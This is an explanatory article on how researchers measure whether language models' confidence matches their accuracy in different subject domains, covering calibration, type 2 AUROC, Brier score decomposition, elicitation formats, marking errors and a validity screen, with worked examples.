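# Measuring whether language models know which domains they are competent in

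## What it means for a model to know where it is competent

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in almost every field, but they are more accurate in some fields than in others. Most will also describe their own reliability if asked. Suppose a user has a contract to check and a chemical reaction to plan, and the model says it is strong in law and weak in chemistry. If that is accurate, the user can save a lot of work by relying on the legal answers and taking the chemistry to someone else. An inaccurate description does harm because it makes the user less careful where the model is unreliable.

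Three different questions bear on that decision:

- Does confidence separate right answers from wrong ones inside a domain? Confidence means any signal, stated or internal, of how likely a model's answer is to be correct, and a domain is a field such as law or chemistry. If the model attaches lower confidence to the chemistry answers it gets wrong, the user can at least find those answers.
- Does average confidence rise and fall with accuracy from one domain to another? A model that is right less often in chemistry ought to be less confident there on the whole.
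- Does the model's explicit claim about a domain match its record there? "I am weak in chemistry" is a domain-level claim, a statement about a whole field, and the model can write it with no chemistry question in front of it. Nothing forces the claim to agree with item-level confidence, the confidence that the same model attaches to each particular answer.

A made-up case shows how far the answers can come apart. Two models each take 100 law questions and 100 chemistry questions, and each gets 90 right in law and 60 right in chemistry. They attach these confidence values, on a scale from 0 to 100:

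| | Law, 90 right answers | Law, 10 wrong answers | Chemistry, 60 right answers | Chemistry, 40 wrong answers | Average in law | Average in chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 100 | 90 | 79 | 96 |

Model A's average confidence in each field equals its accuracy there, but its confidence scores don't distinguish the ten wrong answers in law from the right ones. Model B's scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones within each field, so a user who had learned the cut-off for each field could catch every error. But Model B is more confident in chemistry, where it is less accurate. If asked directly, both models might reply that they are strong in law and weak in chemistry. That would be true of both, but it would contradict Model B's confidence scores.

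A real model can predict its overall accuracy well and still be wrong about where it is weakest. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked 33 models that read both images and text to predict their accuracy on several kinds of visual task before attempting any. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average of 86% and reached 87%. It predicted its lowest accuracy on search in high-resolution images, but scored 94% on that task, one of its best results.

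### A functional definition

Researchers can measure whether a model "knows" its strengths without settling what, if anything, goes on in its mind. The usual word for this ability is metacognition, often defined as cognition about cognition, but Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, point out that experimenters often study "behaviour about behaviour". For example, a person says whether a faint light appeared, then rates how sure they are. The rating is a second-order behaviour because it depends on another behaviour, the person's answer. Animals can produce second-order behaviour without words. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, cite experiments in which rats wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident in the choice they have just made. A researcher can check whether longer waits go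 with correct choices without knowing what the rat feels.

The same approach applies to language models. A model has metacognition in a domain to the degree that its signals about its answers track whether those answers are correct. This definition is narrower than much current usage. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and find no agreed definition for language models. Some papers use the word for any procedure in which a model rereads and revises its output.

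The functional definition does not address consciousness. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports disagreement, even about other primates, over whether metacognition requires conscious awareness. Likewise, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, expressly sets aside the question of subjective experience when describing a "functional introspective awareness" in models made by the AI company Anthropic.

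Lindsey also distinguishes whether a self-report is accurate from whether it is grounded, meaning that it depends on the state it describes. A model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training, and it would write the same phrase whatever its internal structure. A claim about a domain, such as "I am weak in chemistry," could likewise be picked up from text about earlier chatbots. A user planning a reaction can rely on the claim while it is true, but it becomes misleading if a new version of the model gets better at chemistry and still repeats it.

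### Bias, sensitivity and efficiency

Psychologists call answering a question the type 1 task, and judging whether the answer was right the type 2 task. A model can do well at either and badly at the other. Type 2 performance has parts that people often confuse.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of a person taking a general-knowledge quiz who rates every correct answer as 90% likely to be right and every error as 80% likely. She gets 60% of the questions right, but her average confidence is 86%. The 26-point difference is her bias, and a positive bias is overconfidence. Her metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well her confidence separates her correct answers from her wrong ones, is excellent because the two groups of ratings never overlap. If she lowered every rating by 26 points, her bias would be zero and her sensitivity would not change. She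 would still not be calibrated, meaning that her stated confidence would not match the share of answers that are correct at that confidence, because every answer she rated 64% would be right and every answer she rated 54% would be wrong.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, observe that poor calibration leads the user to misread a model's stated confidence, whereas with zero sensitivity that confidence carries no information. A language model can be poorly calibrated and still have some sensitivity. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, but most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they could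 solve than to the ones they couldn't.

Metacognitive efficiency is sensitivity corrected for performance on the task itself. The correction is needed because the less information a person or a model has about a question, the less there is for confidence to draw on. In the extreme case, someone who guesses blindly on two-choice questions is right half the time by luck and has no basis for telling the lucky answers from the unlucky ones. Fleming and Lau conclude that when performance on the task is at chance, sensitivity must be at chance too. Servajean and Servajean warn that a difference in sensitivity between two language models may therefore be a by-product of one being better at the task. Similarly, if a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in chemistry than in law, chemistry may simply be harder for it, with no extra failure of self-monitoring.

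How well a model seems to know its competence also depends on which signal the researcher collects. Steyvers and Peters distinguish explicit (or verbalised) confidence, which the model writes out ("I'm 70% sure"), from implicit confidence, which a researcher takes from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. In the studies they review, implicit confidence tends to separate right from wrong answers better. The same model's confidence can therefore track the correctness of its chemistry answers badly on one signal and tolerably on the other, so a finding about its verbalised confidence may not hold for its internal probabilities.

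A model's claim about a whole domain, such as "I am strong in law", resembles the one-shot self-rating used in psychology, in which a person scores their own memory from 1 to 10 and the experimenter compares the score with test results. Fleming and Lau object that a single rating cannot separate bias from sensitivity. Someone who rates themselves far too high may not notice their failures, or may just dislike giving themselves a low mark. The model's claim has the same problem. To separate bias from sensitivity, a researcher needs to know the model's confidence on many individual law questions and whether it answered each one correctly.

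### Where the question came from

These problems are much older than language models. In the nineteenth century, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow asked for confidence ratings in their experiments on perception. A generation later, Henmon found that confidence and accuracy go together on the whole, but that "the degree of confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy". In 1959 Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner set out the analysis from which the label "type 2" comes. Work on these problems also grew out of memory research. Fleming and colleagues give the examples of the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person is sure they know a name that they cannot produce, and of a student who notices a shaky topic before an exam and goes to the library. In both cases the person judges their own knowledge before giving any answer, and that judgement can influence what they do next.

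Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, posed the question for language models in the form that later work adopted. Their motive was honesty, since a system cannot report its confidence faithfully unless it can recognise what it does and does not know. The models they tested, the largest with 52 billion parameters, are long out of date, but their two measures of confidence are still used. P(True) is measured after the model proposes an answer. The model judges whether that answer is true or false, and P(True) is the probability it gives to "true". P(IK), for "I know", is measured before the model answers, from the question alone. To obtain it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and trained an added output of the model to predict the share that were correct. The large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice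 questions in a suitable format. P(IK) worked well on the kind of question it was trained on but carried over only partly to new kinds of task.

A footnote in the paper raises the concern that P(IK) training might teach a model to estimate how hard a question is in general, rather than whether that particular model can answer it. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text and found that they were somewhat better at predicting their own knowledge than the other's, though the effect was small. The concern is greater for domains, because different models do badly in the same subjects. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) estimate in *Strangers to Themselves* that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in a model's accuracy across subjects is particular to that model. A model could therefore correctly report that it is weak in chemistry by knowing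 only that language models in general are weak in chemistry.

How much the source of a model's claim about its competence matters depends on what the user wants to do. A true claim about chemistry helps a user decide whether to double-check a chemistry answer, wherever the claim came from. But it is nearly useless for choosing between two models for chemistry work, since both will make the same claim.

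### Why one score for a whole model is not enough

Evaluations of confidence usually report a single figure per model. That would be enough if a model's metacognition were equally good in every domain. Researchers have long disputed whether human metacognition is one general ability or several domain-specific ones, and Liu and colleagues treat much of the corresponding question for language models as unexplored. A single score can't help answer that question, partly for arithmetic reasons.

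A common measure of sensitivity is the type 2 AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. Of the two made-up models, Model A scores 0.5 in both law and chemistry. When its answers from the two fields are pooled, it scores 0.70, because most of its wrong answers are in chemistry and all its chemistry answers have low confidence. Model B scores a perfect 1.0 in each field but 0.52 when pooled. Anyone who saw only the pooled scores would pick Model A to flag errors, even though its confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones within either field.

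In early work on P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor on trivia alone. It scored 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a task of supplying the last word of a passage. On arithmetic it scored 0.928, higher than on trivia, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. A user who saw only an average of these scores would not know about the low score on passages or the poor calibration on arithmetic.

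In a more recent case, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, independent researcher Cacioli (2026) collected answers and verbalised confidence from 33 models on up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and sorted the questions into six broad groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a type 2 AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied and professional subjects and 0.485 on natural science, which is no better than chance. The case illustrates how an overall score can conceal differences between domains, but it is rather weak evidence about Gemini. The model's run covered only 981 of the questions, and its scores had the widest spread of all 33 models, so its differences are the most likely to have been exaggerated by luck. Cacioli also found that a single model's domain profile, its set of scores across the six groups, is barely consistent between random halves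 of the questions, and presents the individual profiles as exploratory.

A measure of domain-level estimates can also reward a profile that doesn't distinguish between domains. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scores a profile by how closely its estimated accuracies match a model's actual accuracies across a set of MMLU subjects, with 1 as a perfect match. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a method that assigned every subject the average of the feedback from simulated users scored 0.800, while two methods that estimated each subject separately from the same feedback scored about 0.6. The flat profile scored higher because it was closer to the model's overall accuracy, even though it contains no information about which subjects the model is strongest in. *LADDER* therefore also reports how far the profile is too high or too low overall, and how far it misses the differences between subjects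 once that overall error is removed.

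## Collecting answers and confidence in each domain

To compare how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy in law and in chemistry, a researcher needs to record each question's domain, whether the model answered correctly, and how confident it was. Mistakes in recording these facts have produced striking findings that their author later had to withdraw.

### Choosing domains and questions

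Researchers should assign questions to domains before they see any results, or they may draw the boundaries where the differences look largest. For the atlas of 33 models, Cacioli fixed the six groups in advance and drew 250 questions from each. He left out one MMLU subject, college medicine, because it fits both natural science and the applied and professional group. Each model answered each question in a separate conversation, so earlier answers could not affect later ones.

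A "domain" can be a kind of thinking rather than a field of knowledge. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) groups 524 test items into learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention, executive function, and deciding in advance whether to ask for help. A user cannot infer from a good result for attention whether to trust the model with a contract.

Two-choice questions are easy to score, but they produce many lucky guesses. These correct answers deserve low confidence, so they make even good confidence ratings look less informative. Blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time with four choices and hardly ever with open-ended questions. Open-ended questions are also closest to ordinary use, but free text is hard to mark. They also rule out the M-ratio, the standard measure of metacognitive efficiency, which requires a decision between two alternatives. *Do LLMs Know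 What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) points out that a model answering an open-ended question makes no such decision.

The number of questions needed depends mainly on how many the model gets wrong. Type 2 AUROC compares the model's confidence in its right and wrong answers, so with only five wrong answers, the result depends heavily on those five. In the atlas, the typical combination of one model and one group of subjects had 20 errors, and 28 of the 198 combinations had fewer than ten. A model that is 95% accurate makes about 12 errors in 250 questions and would need 2,000 questions to make 100.

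Harder questions yield errors faster. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) used a standard and a hard set of tasks, and six of the models it tested got only 27% to 52% of the hard set right. But the result then describes confidence on hard questions. Confidence that is unreliable on research-level chemistry may still be reliable on the routine chemistry that most users ask about.

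### Asking for a number

The simplest way to get a confidence value is to ask for one. The atlas prompt asked for a letter from A to D, then for a number from 0 ("pure guess") to 100 ("certain"), in a fixed layout that a program could read. Small details of the wording matter. When Dai and Wang (2026) left out the instruction to give a whole number in pilot runs for *Beyond 0–100*, about 8% of responses contained something other than a whole number, such as "85–90".

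Models use very little of the confidence scale. Dai and Wang tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MMLU, school maths problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Each model's three most common values, usually round numbers, made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings. Gemini gave a rating of exactly 100 for 68.4% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct. This clustering gives many right and wrong answers the same rating, which moves type 2 AUROC towards 0.5.

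The choice of confidence scale also affects the M-ratio, where 1 means that confidence captures all the information available from the task itself. Every model that Dai and Wang tested had a higher M-ratio on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. Every model did worse on a scale from 0 to 5 than on 0 to 100. A scale from 60 to 100 did more harm. The ratings stayed bunched near 100, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, one model put 21.2% of its ratings well outside the permitted range.

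Those figures are weaker evidence for the 0–20 scale than they appear. Dai and Wang calculate the M-ratio by splitting ratings into high and low at 90% or 95% of the scale. With the 90% cut-off, the high ratings on the 0–100 scale are 91 and above, but on the 0–20 scale they are only 19 and 20, which correspond to 95 and 100. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the position of the cut-off. The maths problems also had open-ended answers, whereas the M-ratio requires a two-way decision. Neither problem affects the finding that ratings cluster on round numbers, because it comes from counting the ratings the models wrote.

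In small models the clustering can be almost total. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of a model's ratings were 95 or above, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%. Two models never gave a rating below 50. Saturation on this scale is worse than ordinary overconfidence because no later adjustment can recover differences that the ratings don't contain. Type 2 AUROC still ranged from 0.527 to 0.683 because of the few ratings below the ceiling.

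Results were worse when Cacioli asked the same models to express confidence in words instead of numbers, using ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five of the seven models answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly when asked for a number, but only 0.2% to 4.2% when asked for words. The other two gave readable output for fewer than a third of the questions. The wording may be the cause, since the instruction asked for confidence in "the answer above" without telling the model to answer anything. Researchers should check that a new confidence prompt doesn't change accuracy.

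If a model's internal probabilities are available, a researcher can learn more than the single confidence figure the model writes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a method that reads the probability of every percentage from 0% to 100% at the point where the model would state its confidence. Researchers can also use the method to compare the model's confidence in an answer presented as its own with its confidence in the same answer presented as the user's.

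### Token probabilities and repeated answers

A researcher can also measure confidence without asking about it. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they assign a probability to each token as they go. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli takes the average logarithm of those probabilities:

confidence = (1/L) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_L)]

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, and p(tᵢ) is the probability of token i given the question and the tokens before it. Dividing by L, called length normalisation, keeps a long answer from scoring lower than a short one just because it has more tokens. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The average of their natural logarithms is −0.51, which is the logarithm of 0.6, so the answer scores the same as one in which every token has a probability of 0.6.

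This signal can take any value, so its values don't cluster at round numbers. But it measures how predictable the wording is as well as how likely the answer is to be true, so a correct answer that could be phrased in many ways may score low. It is also unavailable for models whose providers keep token probabilities private.

Another option is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, drew ten answers to each question from models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the largest with 7 billion parameters. On 842 questions for which they had every confidence signal, agreement had about twice the resolution of verbalised confidence. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers given high and low confidence. The method takes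 about ten times as much computation.

### Asking for a decision

In the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, the model makes choices about its answers instead of rating them. After each answer in the first five groups, it must keep or withdraw the answer, then choose whether to bet that it is correct. The main score is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate on right ones. A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 30 points. A model that keeps or withdraws every answer scores zero. In the sixth group, the model chooses before it answers. It can answer directly for full credit if it is right, take a hint for half credit, or decline for quarter credit.

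Decisions are close to what a user wants from a model, but they depend on the stakes as well as on confidence. Ghosh and colleagues set explicit stakes, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one, and zero for a pass. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth p − 2(1 − p) points on average, so a model should answer only when p is above two-thirds. The keep-or-withdraw question doesn't specify the stakes, so a model that withdraws few answers may be sure of them or may just be treating errors as minor. A yes-or-no choice also gives no way to rank the answers the model keeps.

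### Asking about effort and ability

Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked 12 models to rate other qualities as well as confidence on 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, maths, science and understanding people. After each answer, the model gave seven ratings from 1 to 10. Three concerned competence (the effort the task took, the model's understanding and its ability), and three, such as pleasantness, concerned feelings and goals. Confidence came last so that it could not influence the other ratings. The prompt did not define any of these terms, and the researchers treat the ratings only as possible predictors of errors.

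Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted errors better than confidence ratings did. On average, each model's best rating beat confidence by 6.7 to 10.1 percentage points of AUROC, depending on the group of models and the difficulty of the tasks. This margin is probably inflated, because choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results favours ratings that scored well by chance. In a fairer test, which added each rating to a prediction that already used confidence, effort improved the prediction most, while ratings of feelings and goals barely improved it. Effort ratings also overstated success less than confidence ratings did.

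Effort ratings most often worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence ratings worked better on factual recall. The result of comparing maths with history could therefore depend on which rating the researcher chose.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also had models reflect on effort before deciding whether to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 32.2% of the hard questions it chose to answer when it was only given the option to decline, and on 39.4% when it was also told to reflect on effort. Google's Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed, from 52.5% to 53.0%.

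### Scoring the answers

Confidence can only be evaluated against answers that have been marked right or wrong, and automatic marking can be very inaccurate. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* covers 224,000 answers to factual questions from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The original scoring program accepted an answer only if it matched a listed correct answer exactly or was spelled very similarly, so it tended to reject full sentences that contained the right name. Some models write in full sentences much more often than others. Cacioli compared the program's marks with 1,200 human judgements and found that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

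For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the error lowered measured accuracy from 56.0% to 42.7%. It also changed the study's main finding. Earlier versions had ranked Mistral first of the four models for how well its confidence indicated whether its answers were correct, and had reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. With corrected scores, Mistral ranked third. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on trivia questions and was zero on a second set of questions, so Cacioli withdrew the claim of an inverse relationship. The marking errors depended on how each model writes, and they made Mistral's confidence look more informative than it was, whereas random errors would mostly have blurred the differences between models.

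The repaired program also accepts an answer if it contains the words of a listed correct answer, consecutively and in order. Agreement with human markers rose from 0.76 to 0.86. In a further check, however, 18.4% of the answers the new program rejected were correct, and this rate still differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

Marking errors can also be specific to a domain. Ghosh and colleagues had a person check 200 automatically marked answers, and 195 of the marks were right. All five mistakes came from the program that marks symbolic maths, where agreement was only 90%, and each counted a correct answer as wrong. A researcher who checked only the overall rate would not notice that these errors lower the model's measured accuracy in maths.

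### Reading confidence from the output

The atlas study had a different fault. Its program looked for the word "Confidence" followed by a number, then for any whole number between 0 and 100. If it found neither, it recorded a confidence of 50. It did this for 980 of the 1,500 questions for GPT-oss-120B, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download.

The first version of the atlas treated those values as the model's own. It reported a type 2 AUROC of 0.530, close to chance, and the most variable confidence of any model, and it called this combination a distinct kind of failure. The software had created the whole pattern. About 90% of the answers with a filled-in value were correct, and because models' real ratings are mostly near the top of the scale, a value of 50 put hundreds of correct answers at the bottom of the ranking. GPT-oss-120B never wrote 50 itself, so Cacioli could identify and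 remove every filled-in value. On the 518 answers that remained usable, AUROC was 0.800, one of the highest scores in the atlas.

Removing the invented values did not make the model's domain profile reliable. The program had failed to find a number for 59% of natural science questions and 74% of factual recall questions, so the remaining answers are not a random sample. In formal reasoning, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.128 to 0.918, so the model's confidence could tend to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones, or it could separate the two very well. Cacioli advises against interpreting the profile at all.

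Refusals can cause the same problem. In the battery's sixth group, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 declined 71 of 72 questions. The software logged each refusal as an answer the model had kept and bet on, and the scoring program marked it wrong. R1 therefore appeared to be most confident when it was wrong, a result Cacioli has also withdrawn.

### Screening for uninformative confidence

Some confidence signals are not worth analysing further, because the model rates nearly everything the same way. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, proposes a test for this, modelled on personality questionnaires that check whether someone has ticked "true" for every item before anyone interprets their scores. The first version of the screen contained serious errors. The corrected version of November 2026 sorts each model's answers into a table of right and wrong, by high and low confidence.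 A kept answer counts as high confidence. For ratings from 0 to 100, the researcher has to choose a cut-off. The screen then proceeds as follows:

1. Remove unanswered questions and any confidence values that the software supplied, and report how many there were.
2. Check whether at least 95% of the responses are on the same side, all high or all low. This gives only a warning, because a very accurate model ought to keep nearly everything.
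3. Find the share of right answers with low confidence. If it is half or more, and its 95% interval lies wholly above 40%, the signal is Invalid: acting on it would throw away too many good answers.
4. Find the share of wrong answers with high confidence. If it is 95% or more, and its interval lies wholly above 90%, the signal is Invalid because it hardly ever flags an error.
5. Take the low-confidence rate among right answers and subtract the low-confidence rate among wrong ones. If the result is positive and its interval excludes zero, the signal is Invalid because it points the wrong way.
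6. Report the correlation between confidence and correctness, with its interval.

A signal is Indeterminate if it crosses one of these thresholds but doesn't meet the condition on the interval. To be Valid, a signal must cross none of them, and the interval for the difference in step 5 must be entirely below zero, which shows that confidence tracks correctness to some degree. Cacioli added that last requirement after simulating a useless policy that keeps a random 80% of answers. The screen passed this policy about half the time without the requirement and 2% to 3% of the time with it. The screen calculates a share only from ten or more answers of the relevant kind. A signal with too few answers for step 5 is Uncertifiable unless an earlier step has already determined the verdict.

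Cacioli applied the screen to 20 models on the battery's 452 two-choice questions. Fifteen were Valid, four were Indeterminate, and one was Invalid: DeepSeek-R1, which withdrew 95% of its correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but 24 errors are too few to establish that it keeps nearly all of them. Establishing that would take at least 35 errors if the model kept every one, and 139 if it kept 95%. Screening a single domain therefore takes many questions. A model with 95% accuracy would need 700 to make 35 errors.

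The verdicts are unstable. When Cacioli drew random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. Cacioli also chose the corrected rules using the same data, so they still need to be tested on new data. The screen detects a useless signal no better than a plain significance test on the correlation, but it also shows the reason, which determines the remedy. Blanket confidence may call for a different prompt, while an Indeterminate verdict may only call for more questions.

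With ratings from 0 to 100, the screen's result depends heavily on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 50, the screen classifies 24 of the atlas's 33 models as Invalid, because almost none of their ratings are below 50. At cut-offs between 90 and 95, it classifies 28 or 29 of the 33 as Valid. Trying several cut-offs and reporting only the best result will eventually make a useless signal look useful.

### Whether results carry over between formats

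Twenty models took both the battery, which used keep-or-withdraw and betting questions, and the atlas test, which used ratings from 0 to 100. The rank correlation between their type 2 AUROC scores on the two tests was 0.00. DeepSeek-R1 failed the screen on the battery but scored 0.769 on the atlas test. Three of Google's small Gemma 3 models passed the screen but scored between 0.498 and 0.565 on the atlas test, close to chance.

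The two tests used different questions and different formats, so it is unclear which difference produced the zero correlation. Ghosh and colleagues kept the questions the same and asked the Qwen2.5 models for a rating from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a decision to answer or pass. The rank correlations were +0.13 between ratings and labels, −0.07 between ratings and decisions, and +0.25 between labels and decisions. When a model gave a rating of 90 or more, it still chose to pass 26.8% of the time.

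Format alone can therefore change the result greatly, at least in small models whose ratings are nearly all at the ceiling. Milder changes have less effect. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence had an average robustness score of 0.913 when the confidence prompt changed and 0.986 when the answer prompt changed. Confidence was steadier when only the scale or a few words changed than when the prompt asked for verbal expressions, and models of up to 32 billion parameters were the least robust. Rewording a request for a number is fairly safe in a large model, but a finding about stated numbers can't be used to predict how the same model will behave when it has to keep or withdraw an answer.

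### Checklist

Before collecting data:

- Define the domains and assign every question to one.
- Estimate the number of errors per domain from a pilot run, and set the number of questions accordingly.
- Choose the confidence format that the eventual user will rely on, and use the same prompt and scale in every domain.
- If the analysis needs a cut-off between high and low confidence, fix it now.

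Before calculating any scores:

- Compare accuracy with and without the confidence prompt.
- Have people mark a sample of answers from every model and every domain, including answers that the program rejected.
- Count refusals, unreadable answers and missing confidence values by model and domain. Leave them blank and never fill in a default.
- Look at the raw distribution of confidence values, and run the validity screen or a simple correlation with correctness.

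When reporting:

- Give the number of errors and an interval for every domain.
- State the prompt, the scale and any cut-off.
- Release the models' full responses, so that others can find mistakes in the scoring.

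## Separating overconfidence from the ability to spot errors

Suppose a researcher has marked 100 of a model's answers in law and grouped them by the confidence the model stated. The figures are made up:

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 70 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 30 | 12 | 18 | 40% |

The model got 60 of the 100 right. This table is enough to calculate all the usual measures of bias, calibration and sensitivity.

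### Bias and calibration error

Bias is average confidence minus accuracy. Average confidence here is 0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 66, so the bias is +6 points and the model is slightly overconfident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of whether six leading models can match answers to the people who wrote them, calls bias the "Confidence–Correctness Gap". According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), bias is mostly positive when models put their confidence into words.

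Bias lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In the table, the model's confidence is 15 points too high at 90 and 10 points too high at 70, but 10 points too low at 30. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling by ignoring the sign. The researcher sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share right in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight according to its size:

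ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in bin − share right in bin|

Here that is 0.4 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 12 points, twice the bias.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If the researcher put all 100 answers into one bin, the ECE would drop to 6 points, because the errors would cancel again. Very narrow bins can inflate the ECE, because each holds few answers. If a bin holds four answers at 90%, the share right can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated model will miss by at least 10 points. A domain with fewer questions can therefore get a worse ECE by chance, so a comparison between domains needs the same bins and a similar number of questions in each domain.

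### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence, expressed as a probability, and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. At 0.9 confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The model in the table scores 0.234.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that forecasters cannot improve their expected Brier score by stating anything other than their best estimate. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 0.9 gives a worse score of 0.25.

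In 1973 Murphy split the score into three parts, and weather forecasters have used the split ever since. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the derivation. Take a bin in which the stated confidence is p and the share right is q. The average squared error in that bin is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the calibration gap, squared. The term q(1 − q) is what remains even if the stated confidence is exactly right for the bin, because the bin still mixes right and wrong answers. Averaging over the bins, with w as each bin's share of the answers and a as overall accuracy, gives

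Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − a)² + a(1 − a)

These three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The name "reliability" is confusing, since a high value is bad. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) uses "miscalibration" for reliability and "discrimination" for resolution. Resolution is high when the share of correct answers differs a lot across confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and peaks when the model is right half the time. In the example, reliability is 0.015, resolution is 0.021 and uncertainty is 0.240, which gives 0.015 − 0.021 + 0.240 = 0.234.

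A forecaster who states the overall accuracy every time gets a score equal to the uncertainty term. Useful forecasts should beat that benchmark, which requires more resolution than miscalibration. For the model in the table, resolution is only slightly larger than miscalibration.

A person can fail this benchmark while identifying every error. The quiz-taker in Fleming and Lau's example rates her right answers 90% and her wrong ones 80%, which gives her a Brier score of 0.262. If she had rated every answer 60%, the share she got right, she would have scored better, at 0.240. Her resolution is already at its maximum by Fleming and Lau's formula, although they suggest it could be higher if her ratings were more spread out. The formula uses the share of answers that are right at each rating, which is 100% at one and 0% at the other, so spreading out the ratings would improve her calibration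 but not her resolution.

The Brier score is also awkward for comparing domains. A model that is right 90% of the time in law and 50% in chemistry, and always states those figures as its confidence, scores 0.09 in law and 0.25 in chemistry. The whole difference comes from the uncertainty term. A researcher who reports Brier scores by domain should therefore report the three parts too.

### Building the type 2 ROC curve

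To measure sensitivity separately from bias, a researcher can treat each confidence level in turn as a cut-off and count any answer at or above it as "confident". Each cut-off gives two proportions. The type 2 hit rate is the share of right answers that count as confident, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that do. For the model in the table:

| Cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
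|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 30/60 = 0.50 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| 70 | 48/60 = 0.80 | 22/40 = 0.55 |
| 30 | 60/60 = 1.00 | 40/40 = 1.00 |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate and joining the points gives the type 2 ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection theory). The area under it is the type 2 AUROC. With straight lines between the points, the area consists of three strips, each with an area equal to its width times its average height:

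0.25 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.6625

Counting pairs gives the same result. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,224 pairs, and the two tie in 732. Counting ties as half gives 1,590 out of 2,400, or 0.6625. The model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance would, but not by much.

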